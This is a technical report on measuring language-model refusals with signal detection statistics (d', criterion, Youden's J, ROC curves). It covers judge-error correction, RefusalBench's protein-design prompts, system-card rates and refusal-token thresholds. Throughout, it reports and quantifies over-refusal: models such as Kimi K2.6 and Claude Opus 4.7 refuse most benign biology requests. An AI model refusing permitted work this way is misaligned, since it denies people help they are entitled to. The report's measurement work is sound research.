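| Model | Reading | Sequences scored | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | A | 309 | 0.024 | 0.000 |
| Sonnet 5 | B | 844 | 0.832 | 0.376 |
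| Opus 4.8 | A | 452 | 0.281 | 0.015 |
| Opus 4.8 | B | 844 | 0.830 | 0.080 |

Sonnet's true positive rate is about 35 times as high under reading B as under reading A, and Opus's is about three times as high. Reading A discards most of the toxin stand-ins, so it describes only the few that each model examined. Reading B uses the whole set, but Ali and colleagues warn that declining is a policy response that correlates with hazard and doesn't show that the model assessed the sequence.

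Which reading is better depends on the question. A refusal to engage is close to missing data when the question is whether a model can recognize a toxin, but it is the response of interest in a study of refusals. In such a study, Opus's refusals to engage form an operating point by themselves, with a hit rate of 0.763, a false-alarm rate of 0.066 and a d' of 2.22.

Ali and colleagues kept refusals separate from technical failures and missing responses, which matters because the way missing responses are counted can change the results. In a smaller test on 200 sequences, they captured no response from DeepSeek V4 Flash for 65 of them. Its true positive rate was 0.78 on the sequences with a response, and 0.54 if missing responses count as "allow".

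### How judge errors change H and FA

Even with a clear definition, a judge will mislabel some responses. Let R be the true refusal rate on one kind of request. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of refusals that it labels as refusals. Its false-label rate, f, is the share of non-refusals that it labels as refusals. The observed rate has a contribution from each group:

observed rate = R × s + (1 − R) × f

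Suppose a model has H = 0.95 and FA = 0.05, and the judge misses 10% of refusals and mislabels 5% of non-refusals. Then s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, so

observed H = 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.8575

observed FA = 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925

The true d' is 3.29, but the observed rates give about 2.39. The judge's errors also raise c from 0 to 0.13, which makes the model look slightly less ready to refuse than it is. More than half of the observed false alarms are answers that the judge mislabelled as refusals.

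Rearranging the formula shows what the judge does to every rate:

observed rate = f + R × (s − f)

The factor s − f is the judge's own Youden's J, here 0.85. Collot and colleagues point out that any difference between two true rates shrinks by this factor, so the model's J (H − FA) falls from 0.90 to 0.765. Every observed rate must also lie between f and s, so even a perfect detector would appear to have H = 0.90 and FA = 0.05, with d' = 2.93. This is the operating point of model A in the first section.

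This is why Collot and colleagues prefer J, or the equivalent balanced accuracy, for choosing a judge. In one of their examples, where 8.3% of responses broke a rule, one judge caught 76% of violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other responses. A second judge caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second had higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) because most responses contained no violation, but the first had higher J (0.61 against 0.49) and would better preserve differences between models. Refusals of benign requests are often as rare as these violations, so choosing by accuracy can select a judge that misses many of them.

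### Correcting for the judge

Solving the formula for R gives a correction:

R = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, the correction gives (0.8575 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.95 and (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.05, which are the true rates. Rogan and Gladen published it for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. The evaluator estimates s and f from a calibration set, a sample of responses with human labels.

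Small errors in those estimates matter most when refusals are rare. Suppose the true FA is 0.01 and the judge is the same as before, so the observed rate is 0.0585. If the calibration set gives an f of 0.04 instead of 0.05, the corrected FA is about 0.02, and d' falls by 0.30. If it gives 0.06, the corrected FA is slightly below zero. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the corrected rate is negative whenever the observed rate is lower than the false-label rate. A negative rate has no z value, so d' can't be calculated.

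A poor judge makes the correction unstable because dividing by J = s − f magnifies sampling error. The correction multiplies the standard error of the observed rate by 1.2 when J is 0.85 and by 3.3 when J is 0.3, before adding any uncertainty about s and f. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, relates this to an older result that the variance of the corrected estimate scales as 1/J².

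An observed rate of zero is not reassuring either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in automated customer transactions and, in one test, reported none. When f = 0, an observed rate of zero stays zero after correction, whatever the sensitivity. Similarly, LlamaGuard-3 gave 0.0% for one version of Gemma where phrase matching found 36%, and no formula can recover the second figure from the first.

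One model's responses may be easier for a judge to label than another's, which complicates comparisons between models. Fiedler tested this on exam questions rather than refusals. With the same judge, J was 0.18 for one model's biology answers and 0.53 for another's. Correcting both models' results with one model's calibration can reverse their apparent order and produce a confidence interval that excludes the true difference. In a simulation with a weak judge and a large difference in J between the models, this shared correction was worse than no correction.

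For refusals, s and f may also differ between harmful and harmless requests. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) found that phrase matching caught most refusals of harmless requests but differed slightly from human labels on harmful ones. The calibration set should therefore include responses from every model and to both kinds of request. Fiedler found that PPI++ was more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction. PPI++ starts with the refusal rate in the human-labelled sample, then adjusts it according to how far the judge's rate on the full test differs from its rate on that sample.

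### Ordered labels

An evaluator doesn't have to force every response into two categories. If the judge labels each one "comply", "partial" or "refuse", the evaluator can draw the line in two places. A strict definition counts only "refuse", and a lenient one also counts "partial". In the invented example, if blocks and safe alternatives count as "refuse", and clarifying questions and empty outputs count as "comply", the two definitions give these operating points:

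- strict: FA = 0.05, H = 0.85, d' = 2.68, c = 0.30
- lenient: FA = 0.15, H = 0.93, d' = 2.51, c = −0.22

Sorting the same set of responses into k ordered labels gives k − 1 operating points, not counting the corners of the ROC plot, where every response or no response counts as a refusal. Like confidence ratings, these labels let an evaluator start to check the equal-variance model, under which d' should be the same at every point. Gondil's self-prediction study also uses strict and lenient definitions of refusal.

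In *RefusalBench*, three judges from different companies vote on where each response falls on an ordered scale of compliance. If all three disagree, the most restrictive label wins. Compared with taking the middle label, this rule can raise H and FA but never lower them. The scale also captures behaviour that a binary label hides, such as hedging while still giving some help. Nine of the 18 frontier models in this part of the benchmark often did this on dual-use prompts.

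The method assumes that a partial answer reflects an intermediate level of apparent harm, but this isn't always true. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a model that was asked how to annihilate bed bugs said it couldn't give specific pest control advice because it was an AI, then offered general information. This response is moderately helpful, but it doesn't suggest a moderate level of apparent harm. If many partial answers are like this one, the lenient operating point reflects both caution and claims of inability, and a difference in d' between the two points may be unrelated to the shapes of the underlying distributions.

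## Calculating discrimination and criterion from one pair of rates

Once every response has a label, an evaluator can calculate d', c and J from four counts.

1. Count the hits, misses, false alarms and correct answers for one configuration of the system.
2. Calculate corrected rates: H = (hits + 0.5) / (harmful requests + 1) and FA = (false alarms + 0.5) / (benign requests + 1).
3. Calculate d' and c from the corrected rates, and J from the uncorrected rates, since it doesn't use z.
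4. Attach an interval to each measure.

The first step specifies one configuration because pooling counts from different thresholds lowers the calculated d'. Suppose a detector with d' = 2 has H = 0.977 and FA = 0.5 under one system prompt, and H = 0.5 and FA = 0.023 under another. With equal numbers of requests under each prompt, pooling the counts gives H = 0.739 and FA = 0.261, so d' appears to be 1.28. Calculating d' for each prompt and then averaging, as Gupta and Tanwisuth do, gives the correct value of 2.

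### Rates of zero and one

A model that refuses every harmful request has H = 1, and z(1) is infinite. Step 2 avoids this with the log-linear correction, which adds half an observation to each of the four cells. With 235 refusals in 235 trials, the corrected hit rate is 235.5/236, or 0.998. Gupta and Tanwisuth use this correction, as does *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*.

The main alternative is the 1/(2N) rule, where N is the number of trials of one kind. It replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), and leaves all other rates unchanged. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two corrections in simulated experiments with a known true d'. On average, the log-linear estimates were always too low. The 1/(2N) estimates could be too high or too low, and were usually further from the true value. With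 a true d' of 3, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and 100 trials, the log-linear estimates averaged 2.98 and the 1/(2N) estimates averaged 3.12.

Both rules did much worse when the simulated observer said yes to almost everything. With a true d' of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.95, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average d' of 0.56 at 100 trials and 0.95 at 400.

Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, nevertheless prefer the 1/(2N) rule, citing an objection that Hautus used unrealistically low thresholds and high hit rates. The objection may be fair for hearing experiments, but some language models refuse nearly everything in a test, so the log-linear correction seems better for refusals.

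### The biology RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (unrelated to a 2025 question-answering benchmark with the same name) provides rates for 19 models, collected in May 2026. Its prompts cover 47 tasks in computational protein design, each in three versions with different target proteins. The benign version uses a human protein with no biosecurity flag, the borderline version uses a protein from a dangerous pathogen, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from an organism under the tightest controls. For example, one task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a human growth-factor receptor (benign), a tuberculosis protein (borderline) or a staphylococcal toxin (dual-use).

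The matching is meant to make the target the only difference, but the wording also varies a little. In that triple, the benign prompt is a request for "low-nanomolar" binding, and the dual-use prompt is a request for tighter, "sub-nanomolar" binding.

Each model received each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7, which allows some randomness in the replies, for about 235 trials per model in each tier. The researchers also wrote 15 positive-control prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. These ask for usable instructions to optimize something harmful, with no defensive or medical purpose. Each model also received these prompts five times, for 75 trials per model.

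The two sets of dangerous prompts lead to two versions of J:

- J_A = refusal rate on dual-use prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts
- J_B = refusal rate on the positive control − refusal rate on benign prompts

For Grok 4.20, H on the dual-use prompts is 0.817 and FA is 0.030, so J_A is 0.787. The uncorrected rates give z(H) = 0.90 and z(FA) = −1.88, so d' is 2.79 and c is 0.49. The log-linear correction lowers these slightly, to 2.75 and 0.48. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, H is 0.953 and FA is 0.915, so J_A is only 0.038. With the correction, its d' is 0.30 and its c is −1.51. Kimi refuses more dual-use prompts than Grok, but it also refuses almost all the benign ones.

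The table adds two models for which the choice of positive class matters a great deal. The values of d' and c are calculated here from the published rates with the log-linear correction.

| Model | Dual-use refused | Control refused | Benign refused | J_A | J_B | d' (dual-use) | d' (control) | c (dual-use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 100% | 3.0% | 0.787 | 0.970 | 2.75 | 4.33 | 0.48 |
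| Kimi K2.6 | 95.3% | 100% | 91.5% | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.30 | 1.12 | −1.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 96.0% | 3.8% | 0.132 | 0.922 | 0.80 | 3.43 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 42.1% | 10.7% | 4.3% | 0.379 | 0.064 | 1.50 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro refuses nearly all the explicitly harmful prompts and answers most of the dual-use ones. It may be failing to detect dangerous targets, or it may be following a policy of helping with legitimate research. The work requested in the dual-use prompts does have legitimate uses, since a protein that binds a toxin might serve as an antidote. J_A therefore depends on the view that a model should refuse such work, and many biologists would dispute that view.

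*RefusalBench* favors J_A because telling matched prompts apart is harder. But as of 21 November 2026, its online leaderboard uses J_B and calls it the paper's headline metric. Gemini 3.1 Pro is third on the leaderboard but would be eighth of the original 19 models by J_A.

Strangely, GPT-5.4 Mini refused the less dangerous prompts more often. Labelling may explain part of this, because three language models judged responses to the main prompts, while a phrase-matching program judged those to the control. Indirect refusals, where the model deflects or answers a different question, made up 14.9 percentage points of GPT-5.4 Mini's 42.1% refusal rate on the main prompts, and phrase matching could easily miss those. But direct refusals alone were 27.2%, still well above the 10.7% on the control.

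The benchmark also defines a strict refusal in three ways. The methods section includes direct refusals and non-responsive outputs, the results section includes direct and indirect refusals, and a supplement says the main test included all three. Under these definitions, GPT-5.4 Mini's hit rate on dual-use prompts would be 31.0%, 42.1% and 45.9%, respectively. The published rates for each model use the results section's definition.

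All five researchers work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and report that models have refused routine tasks in their own work. This gives them a reason to care about over-refusal, and perhaps to label more prompts benign than a biosecurity specialist would. They published their code and main prompts, so others can check the labels, but withheld the text of the control prompts.

### Intervals for d', c and J

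The standard-error formula in the section on choosing requests applies here, with the corrected rates. The standard error of c is half that of d', because c contains the same two z values multiplied by ½. For J, the formula is

SE(J) = √[ H(1 − H)/n_S + FA(1 − FA)/n_N ]

With 235 trials on each side, the 95% margin of error for d' is ±0.37 for Grok and ±0.36 for Kimi. Kimi's d' of 0.30 is therefore compatible with no discrimination.

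These margins are too narrow because the 235 trials are five trials each of 47 prompts, and trials of the same prompt tend to agree. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the majority response changed from an answer to a refusal on 23 prompts, and 112 individual trials changed in the same direction, close to the 115 there would have been if all five trials of those prompts had changed together. If trials agreed perfectly, the four repeats of each prompt would add no information, the effective sample size would be 47, and Grok's margin would grow by a factor of √5, to ±0.82.

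Resampling the requests removes the need to guess how closely the trials agree. For *RefusalBench*, an evaluator would draw 47 triples at random with replacement, keep every trial of each triple drawn, and recalculate d', c and J. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of each statistic's values form its interval. Drawing whole triples also keeps the benign and dual-use versions of each task together, which narrows the interval for J if a model tends to refuse both versions of some tasks.

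*RefusalBench* does neither. Its intervals for refusal rates count every trial separately, and its intervals for J treat the benign and dual-use prompts as coming from different bundles, although every bundle contains one of each. It resamples the five trials of each prompt, but that measures only how much a model's responses vary on the same prompt. Readers usually want to know how the result would change with other prompts of the same kind.

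Suero and colleagues simulated small experiments, with 20 to 80 trials of each kind, and found that the standard-error formula also severely overestimated the variance of d' in some plausible conditions. They recommend a method by Miller, which calculates z for every possible number of hits and takes the variance of these values, weighted by their binomial probabilities. Adding the variance calculated the same way for false alarms gives the variance of d'.

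Regression offers another route. If x is +½ for a harmful request and −½ for a benign one, the equal-variance model becomes

P(refusal) = Φ(d'x − c)

A probit regression (one that uses Φ to turn a score into a probability) can estimate d' and c directly. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* used this method for doctors who each judged 48 written cases, half of which called for an urgent referral. Calculating d' separately for each doctor required a correction because some doctors had no hits or no false alarms. The regression needed no correction, and it also allowed for repeated judgements by the same doctor.

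Regression doesn't help if the model under test never misses, because the estimate of d' then increases without limit. *RefusalBench* had this problem in a related regression and had to leave the dual-use tier out of its main estimate, because Anthropic's models refused every prompt in that tier.

### Equal J, unequal d'

Two models can have the same J but very different d'. In this invented example, J is 0.60 for both:

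| | H | FA | J | d' | c | Highest J at this d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.68 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Model Y | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 2.61 | −1.02 | 0.81 |

Under the equal-variance model,

J = Φ(d'/2 − c) − Φ(−d'/2 − c)

For a given d', J is highest at c = 0. Model X is already at c = 0, so moving its threshold can't improve J. Model Y's threshold is far too low to maximize J. Raising it until c = 0 would improve J, reducing H to 0.90 and FA to 0.10.

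J better describes how a system behaves at its current threshold, because it counts the errors that users encounter. If the equal-variance model is roughly right, d' predicts how the same system could perform at another threshold. Publishing H and FA lets readers calculate either measure.

### The ceiling on a perfect record

The log-linear correction limits d' to a maximum that depends on the number of harmful and benign requests in the test. A model that refuses all of 8 harmful requests and none of 20 benign ones has a corrected H of 8.5/9 and a corrected FA of 0.5/21, so its d' is 3.57. A model that refuses all of 600 harmful requests and none of 250 benign ones has a d' of 6.02.

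The ceiling on d' can distort comparisons within a single study. In one experiment in *Joint attention supports working memory when gaze cues are reliable and task-relevant*, a psychology paper that uses the 1/(2N) rule, some conditions had more trials than others, so the highest possible d' was 3.18 in one condition and 1.93 in another. People with perfect memory in both would seem to remember better in the first.

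Repeated trials also raise the maximum d'. A model that refuses all 47 dual-use prompts once has z(H) = 2.31. If it refuses each of them five times, z(H) becomes 2.86 and d' rises by 0.55, although the evaluator has tested no new requests. Repetition may also affect Gupta and Tanwisuth's results for proprietary models. Their d' of 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro must come from more than 30 responses, presumably several to each request, because 30 responses allow a corrected d' of at most 3.73, however they are divided between harmful and benign requests.

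### Did Claude Opus 4.7 lose discrimination?

As the first section showed, a lower threshold alone could explain a fall in J as large as the one between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The actual rates give these corrected values:

| Version | Dual-use refused | Borderline refused | Benign refused | J_A | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 91.9% | 32.9% | 0.671 | 3.30 | −1.21 |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 91.5% | 33.3% | 0.667 | 3.29 | −1.22 |
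| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 96.2% | 76.6% | 0.234 | 2.14 | −1.79 |

Version 4.7 has a lower d' and a lower criterion, but the dual-use tier can't show whether its discrimination fell or only its threshold did. All three versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the correction gives each the same z(H) of 2.86, and any increase in FA then reduces d', whatever its cause. If d' had really stayed at 3.29 while FA rose to 0.766, H would be about 0.99997. The expected number of misses in 235 trials would be less than 0.01, so version 4.7 would almost certainly still have refused every prompt.

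The perfect record also doesn't provide a useful interval. Resampling the prompts never produces a miss, so z(H) never varies. If the 47 prompts are treated as the sample, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for a perfect record, extends down to a hit rate of 92.4%. At that hit rate, d' for Opus 4.5 would be about 1.9, but d' has no upper limit.

The borderline tier is more informative because the models answered some of its prompts. Treating the borderline prompts as the signal gives a d' of 1.83 for version 4.5, 1.79 for 4.6 and 1.03 for 4.7. A lower threshold alone would have left this d' unchanged and raised version 4.7's refusal rate on borderline prompts to about 99.5%. The observed rate was 96.2%, which suggests some loss of discrimination.

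The evidence that discrimination fell is thin, though. All the borderline prompts that Anthropic's models answered were scripting tasks, and the benchmark has only five of those. Version 4.7 answered about nine borderline trials, roughly two prompts' worth. If it had refused those too, its d' for this tier would be 2.14, higher than that of either earlier version. Version 4.7 also switched to refusing on 23 prompts and to answering on none, a pattern that a lower threshold for refusing would also produce. These rates best support the conclusion that readiness to refuse increased, but whether discrimination also fell remains unclear.

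The change may lie outside the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* distinguishes refusals by an input filter, the model and an output filter, and the *RefusalBench* rates combine them. On the positive control, every refusal from Anthropic's models was a content-filter notice instead of a written reply. *RefusalBench* also tested four other system prompts on a subset of 36 prompts, and Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all of them. Amazon Nova Pro, by contrast, went from refusing nothing to refusing 86.7% when the system prompt instructed it to refuse if in doubt.

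This pattern points to a filter outside the model. However, describing the user as a credentialed researcher in the system prompt raised Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on benign prompts from 41.7% to 61.7%, so at least part of the system responds to that prompt. Either way, d' and c describe Anthropic's whole service, not the model alone.

Claude Opus 4.8 partly reversed the change. According to the leaderboard, it refused 57% of benign prompts and still refused every dual-use prompt, which gives a corrected d' of 2.68 and a c of −1.52. Two of the three judges were new, so the comparison with version 4.7 is approximate.

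### Refusal rates in system cards

AI companies publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic gives a harmless response rate for requests that violate its policy and a refusal rate for benign ones. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on one of these cards, gives a harmless response rate of 99.78% and a benign refusal rate of 0.23% for Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a harmless response rate of 98.76%, and the commentary gives a benign refusal rate of 0.13%.

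Using the harmless rate as H gives the following values, without a correction because the calculation requires the numbers of requests.

| Model | H | FA | J | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 0.9876 | 0.0013 | 0.986 | 5.26 | 0.38 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.9978 | 0.0023 | 0.996 | 5.68 | −0.01 |

The commentary treats the higher refusal rate on benign requests as an important step backwards. On these figures, Opus 4.5 refuses more readily than Opus 4.1 but also discriminates better.

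That conclusion needs several qualifications. A harmless response isn't always a refusal, so H may be too high. The two harmless rates come from different cards, and the tests may have changed between them. When rates are this close to 0 and 1, small errors also change d' a lot. Sonnet 4.5's benign refusal rate was 0.05% and Opus 4.5's was 0.23%, a difference that changes d' by 0.46, about as much as the difference between 32% and 50% would. A judge that mislabels one answer in 500 as a refusal could account for nearly all of Opus 4.5's false alarms.

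Most importantly, the requests are easy. The commentary calls the harmful-request test saturated, meaning that models score too close to 100% for the test to distinguish them. On the benign biology prompts in *RefusalBench*, the same Opus 4.5 had a false-alarm rate of 32.9%. A February 2026 system card shows that Anthropic had developed experimental, harder sets of both harmful and benign requests, which should give more useful values of d'.

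The executive summaries of more recent cards describe changes in words. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Both H and FA rose, so c fell. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without its production safeguards, the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the test and refused malicious requests least often. Both rates were low, so c was high. Neither description shows whether d' changed, which depends on how far each rate moved on the z scale.

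Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 is more encouraging about discrimination. It describes high harmless response rates and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and a high refusal threshold alone would not produce both. However, these results are for single requests. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warned in November 2026 that such tests may not reveal how models behave in longer conversations.

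Companies also advertise changes in only one of the two rates. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. If H stayed the same, the reduction would raise d' by 0.41 from a starting false-alarm rate of 10%, and by 0.24 from a starting rate of 0.2%. If Anthropic achieved the reduction by raising a threshold, H would have fallen too, and d' might not have changed.

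## Building an ROC curve from a refusal score

An ordinary chat model returns only text, so labelling its responses to a set of requests gives one operating point. The evaluator can't move the model's threshold, if it has one, to find the rest of the curve. This is why Gupta and Tanwisuth drew their ROC curves from a formula.

Trying several system prompts gives more points, but they don't necessarily lie on one ROC curve. When the threshold is lowered, the system still refuses everything it refused before, plus some other requests. A stricter system prompt could instead make the model refuse more questions about chemistry but fewer about locks.

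To measure a whole ROC curve, the evaluator needs a refusal score, a number for each request that is higher when the model is closer to refusing. The score can be the probability of a token trained to signal refusal, or the probability that the response opens with a phrase like "I can't". Later sections cover scores based on the model's internal activations and on how often it refuses the same request across repeated attempts.

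### From scores to a curve

1. Score every harmful and benign request.
2. Sort the requests from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Start at (0, 0), with the threshold above the highest score.
4. Lower the threshold past one score at a time. Passing a harmful request raises H by 1/n_S, so the curve goes up. Passing a benign request raises FA by 1/n_N, so the curve goes right.
5. Stop at (1, 1), when the threshold has passed every score.

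If several requests have the same score, the threshold passes them together. A tie between harmful and benign requests produces a diagonal step.

Suppose four harmful requests score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four benign ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Score just passed | Type of request | FA | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | harmful | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | harmful | 0 | 0.50 |
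| 0.7 | benign | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | harmful | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | benign | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | harmful | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.2 | benign | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.1 | benign | 1 | 1 |

The AUC is the share of harmful–benign pairs in which the harmful request has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The harmful requests at 0.9 and 0.8 each outrank all four benign ones, the one at 0.6 outranks three, and the one at 0.3 outranks two. That makes 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is about 0.81. Measuring the area under the curve gives the same answer, since it consists of four strips, each 0.25 wide, with heights of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.

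Only the order of the scores affects the curve. Taking the logarithm or the square of every score would leave all nine points where they are. The score therefore doesn't have to be an accurate probability, although a threshold of 0.5 means little if it isn't.

### Refusal tokens

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained a model to produce such a score. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had no instruction training, on example responses. Each refusal began with a special refuse token, and every other response began with a respond token.

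After this training, the model assigns a probability to the refuse token before it writes anything. The system emits the refuse token if that probability exceeds a threshold T, which the developer can change without retraining. The model then writes the rest of the response, having learned that a refusal normally follows the refuse token.

Jain and colleagues illustrate this with the question of when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, the model emits the refuse token, followed by an explanation that H. G. Wells wrote the book. Raising the threshold makes it emit the respond token instead, followed by the answer that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

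That question is not harmful, and it is typical of CoCoNot, the dataset that supplied the refusals. CoCoNot has five categories: safety, incomplete requests, indeterminate requests, unsupported requests, and requests that treat the model as human. The "signal" in this experiment is therefore any request the model should refuse for any reason, so H does not measure how well the model detects harm.

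The training data combined general conversations with about 10,000 CoCoNot refusals. Some versions of the model also trained on about 1,000 contrast examples, which are requests that the model should answer but that resemble ones it should refuse. The test had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 that it should answer. All 379 were close to the boundary between the two kinds.

The refuse token doesn't guarantee a refusal, so Jain and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B judge the finished responses. Its labels matched theirs on about 91% of a sample of 150. In 12 of the 13 disagreements, the judge labelled a qualified answer as an answer when it was a refusal under the test's rubric.

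Changing T moved the model along a curve on which correct and mistaken refusals rose together. When the training data included contrast examples, training with the tokens produced more correct refusals at the same rate of mistaken ones than training without the tokens.

### What the sweep shows about equal variance

A threshold sweep can test the equal-variance model, which most studies of refusals have to assume. In *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026) read 12 points off the published curve for the model trained without contrast examples. Five of those points are below, with d' and c calculated for this report.

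| FA | H | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.081 | 0.722 | 1.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.283 | 0.923 | 2.00 | −0.43 |
| 0.340 | 0.957 | 2.13 | −0.65 |
| 0.383 | 0.959 | 2.04 | −0.72 |
| 0.632 | 0.977 | 1.66 | −1.17 |

At 11 of the 12 points, d' lies between 1.91 and 2.13, while c falls from 0.42 to −0.72. This is close to what the theory predicts for one detector with a moving threshold. At the last point, d' drops to 1.66, which may be due to judge errors. If the judge missed even 2% of refusals, the observed H could not exceed 0.98.

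The points are approximate. One has both a slightly lower H and a slightly higher FA than its neighbour, which can't happen when only the threshold changes. Yi and colleagues may have misread the graph slightly, or the model's responses and their labels may have varied between runs.

Plotting z(H) against z(FA) provides another check. If both distributions are normal, with standard deviations σ_S for harmful requests and σ_N for benign ones, the points lie on a straight line:

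z(H) = (σ_N/σ_S) × z(FA) + (μ_S − μ_N)/σ_S

The slope is 1 if the spreads are equal and less than 1 if the harmful requests are more spread out. A line fitted to the 12 refusal-token points has a slope of 0.93.

Yi and colleagues also read 19 usable points from a sweep of RESPECT, a system that answers questions about informed consent and has an adjustable classifier threshold. The slope there is only 0.43. As FA rises from 0.11 to 0.42, H stays at about 0.96, and d' falls from 2.97 to 2.01. Lowering the threshold mostly adds false alarms, whereas extrapolating from d' at the strict end of the curve would lead one to expect it to catch nearly all the remaining attacks.

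Yi and colleagues interpret both sweeps more favourably. Their measure of discrimination, K, replaces z with the log-odds, so K = ln[H/(1 − H)] − ln[FA/(1 − FA)], and their model predicts that K stays constant as the threshold moves. For the refusal tokens, K has a mean of 3.47 and a standard deviation of 0.16, which fits that prediction well. For RESPECT, the mean is 4.23 and the standard deviation is 0.46, but K tends to fall as FA rises, so some of the variation is systematic. RESPECT's test had only 36 legitimate questions and 100 attacks, so neither reading is certain.

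### The cost of a sweep

*Refusal Tokens* also mentions another way to change the refusal rate, which is to add a fixed bias b to the refuse token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability). If the refuse and respond tokens share all the probability and the system picks the likelier one, this is the same as setting

T = 1/(1 + e^b)

For example, a bias of 2.2 is equivalent to a threshold of 0.1.

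*Do Stop Me Now* (2025), a study of detecting stock responses early, describes the refusal-token method as a "cheap sweep". One pass through the model per request gives the token's probability, and sorting these probabilities lets us test every threshold without generating responses. This method assumes that the token always determines whether the response is a refusal.

To avoid this assumption, an evaluator can generate two responses to each request, one after the refuse token and one after the respond token, and label both. If the system always picks the most likely next token, every threshold selects one of these two responses, so the sweep needs no further generation. The curve may not reach the corners of the plot, because the model may refuse some requests even after the respond token and answer others after the refuse token.

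### Several tokens, several thresholds

Jain and colleagues also trained a version with a separate refuse token for each of CoCoNot's five categories. They describe two ways of applying thresholds to these tokens:

- Category thresholding considers the refuse token with the highest probability. The system emits it if it belongs to a category that the developer has selected and exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, the system emits whichever token has the highest probability.
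- Sum thresholding adds up the probabilities of all five refuse tokens and allows a refusal only if the total exceeds the threshold.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose the model gives the safety token a probability of 0.25, the unsupported token 0.20, the other three refuse tokens a combined 0.15, and the respond token 0.40. With a category threshold of 0.3, the model answers, because no single refuse token reaches 0.3 and the respond token is the most likely. With a sum threshold of 0.5, it refuses, because the refuse tokens total 0.60.

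The sum is a single score, so it gives one ROC curve. Using a separate threshold for each category does not give a single curve, because two settings can have the same overall FA but different H. Separate thresholds are still useful because a developer may want a low threshold for dangerous requests and a high one for incomplete requests, where a wrong guess does the user little harm. Jain and colleagues report that suppressing the tokens of individual categories gives precise control over those kinds of refusal.

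Later work has kept the categories but often replaced the thresholds with other controls. *MOSAIC* (2026) trains a control token for each safety category without changing the underlying model, and the developer can switch on any combination of these tokens. Five tokens would give 32 combinations, each with its own operating point, but no score for ranking requests. According to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), Alagharu and colleagues used refusal-token training to create separate internal directions for different categories.

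*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) presents a method for adjusting refusals without training. The method runs the model with and without an extreme system prompt to find the tokens associated with refusal. It then makes those tokens more or less likely at the start of the response, depending on how the model's confidence compares with an adaptive threshold.

Thresholds remain common in systems that add a separate detector or checking step. *RISA* (2026), which inspects a model's first response and may then change it, swept its refusal threshold and found that raising it slightly reduced over-refusal but could let more harmful requests through. It concludes that a single hand-picked threshold can't replace calibration for each model. A score of 0.6 may be high for one model and ordinary for another, even if both have the same AUC.

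One threshold can also work better for some kinds of harmful request than for others. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations to flag unsafe requests that include images. Three of the four types of unsafe request stayed fairly easy to separate from benign ones across a range of thresholds, but the fourth had a much sharper trade-off between catching unsafe requests and flagging benign ones. A single ROC curve for all four types would hide this difference, so plotting a separate curve for each type is also useful.

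### The probability of a refusal phrase

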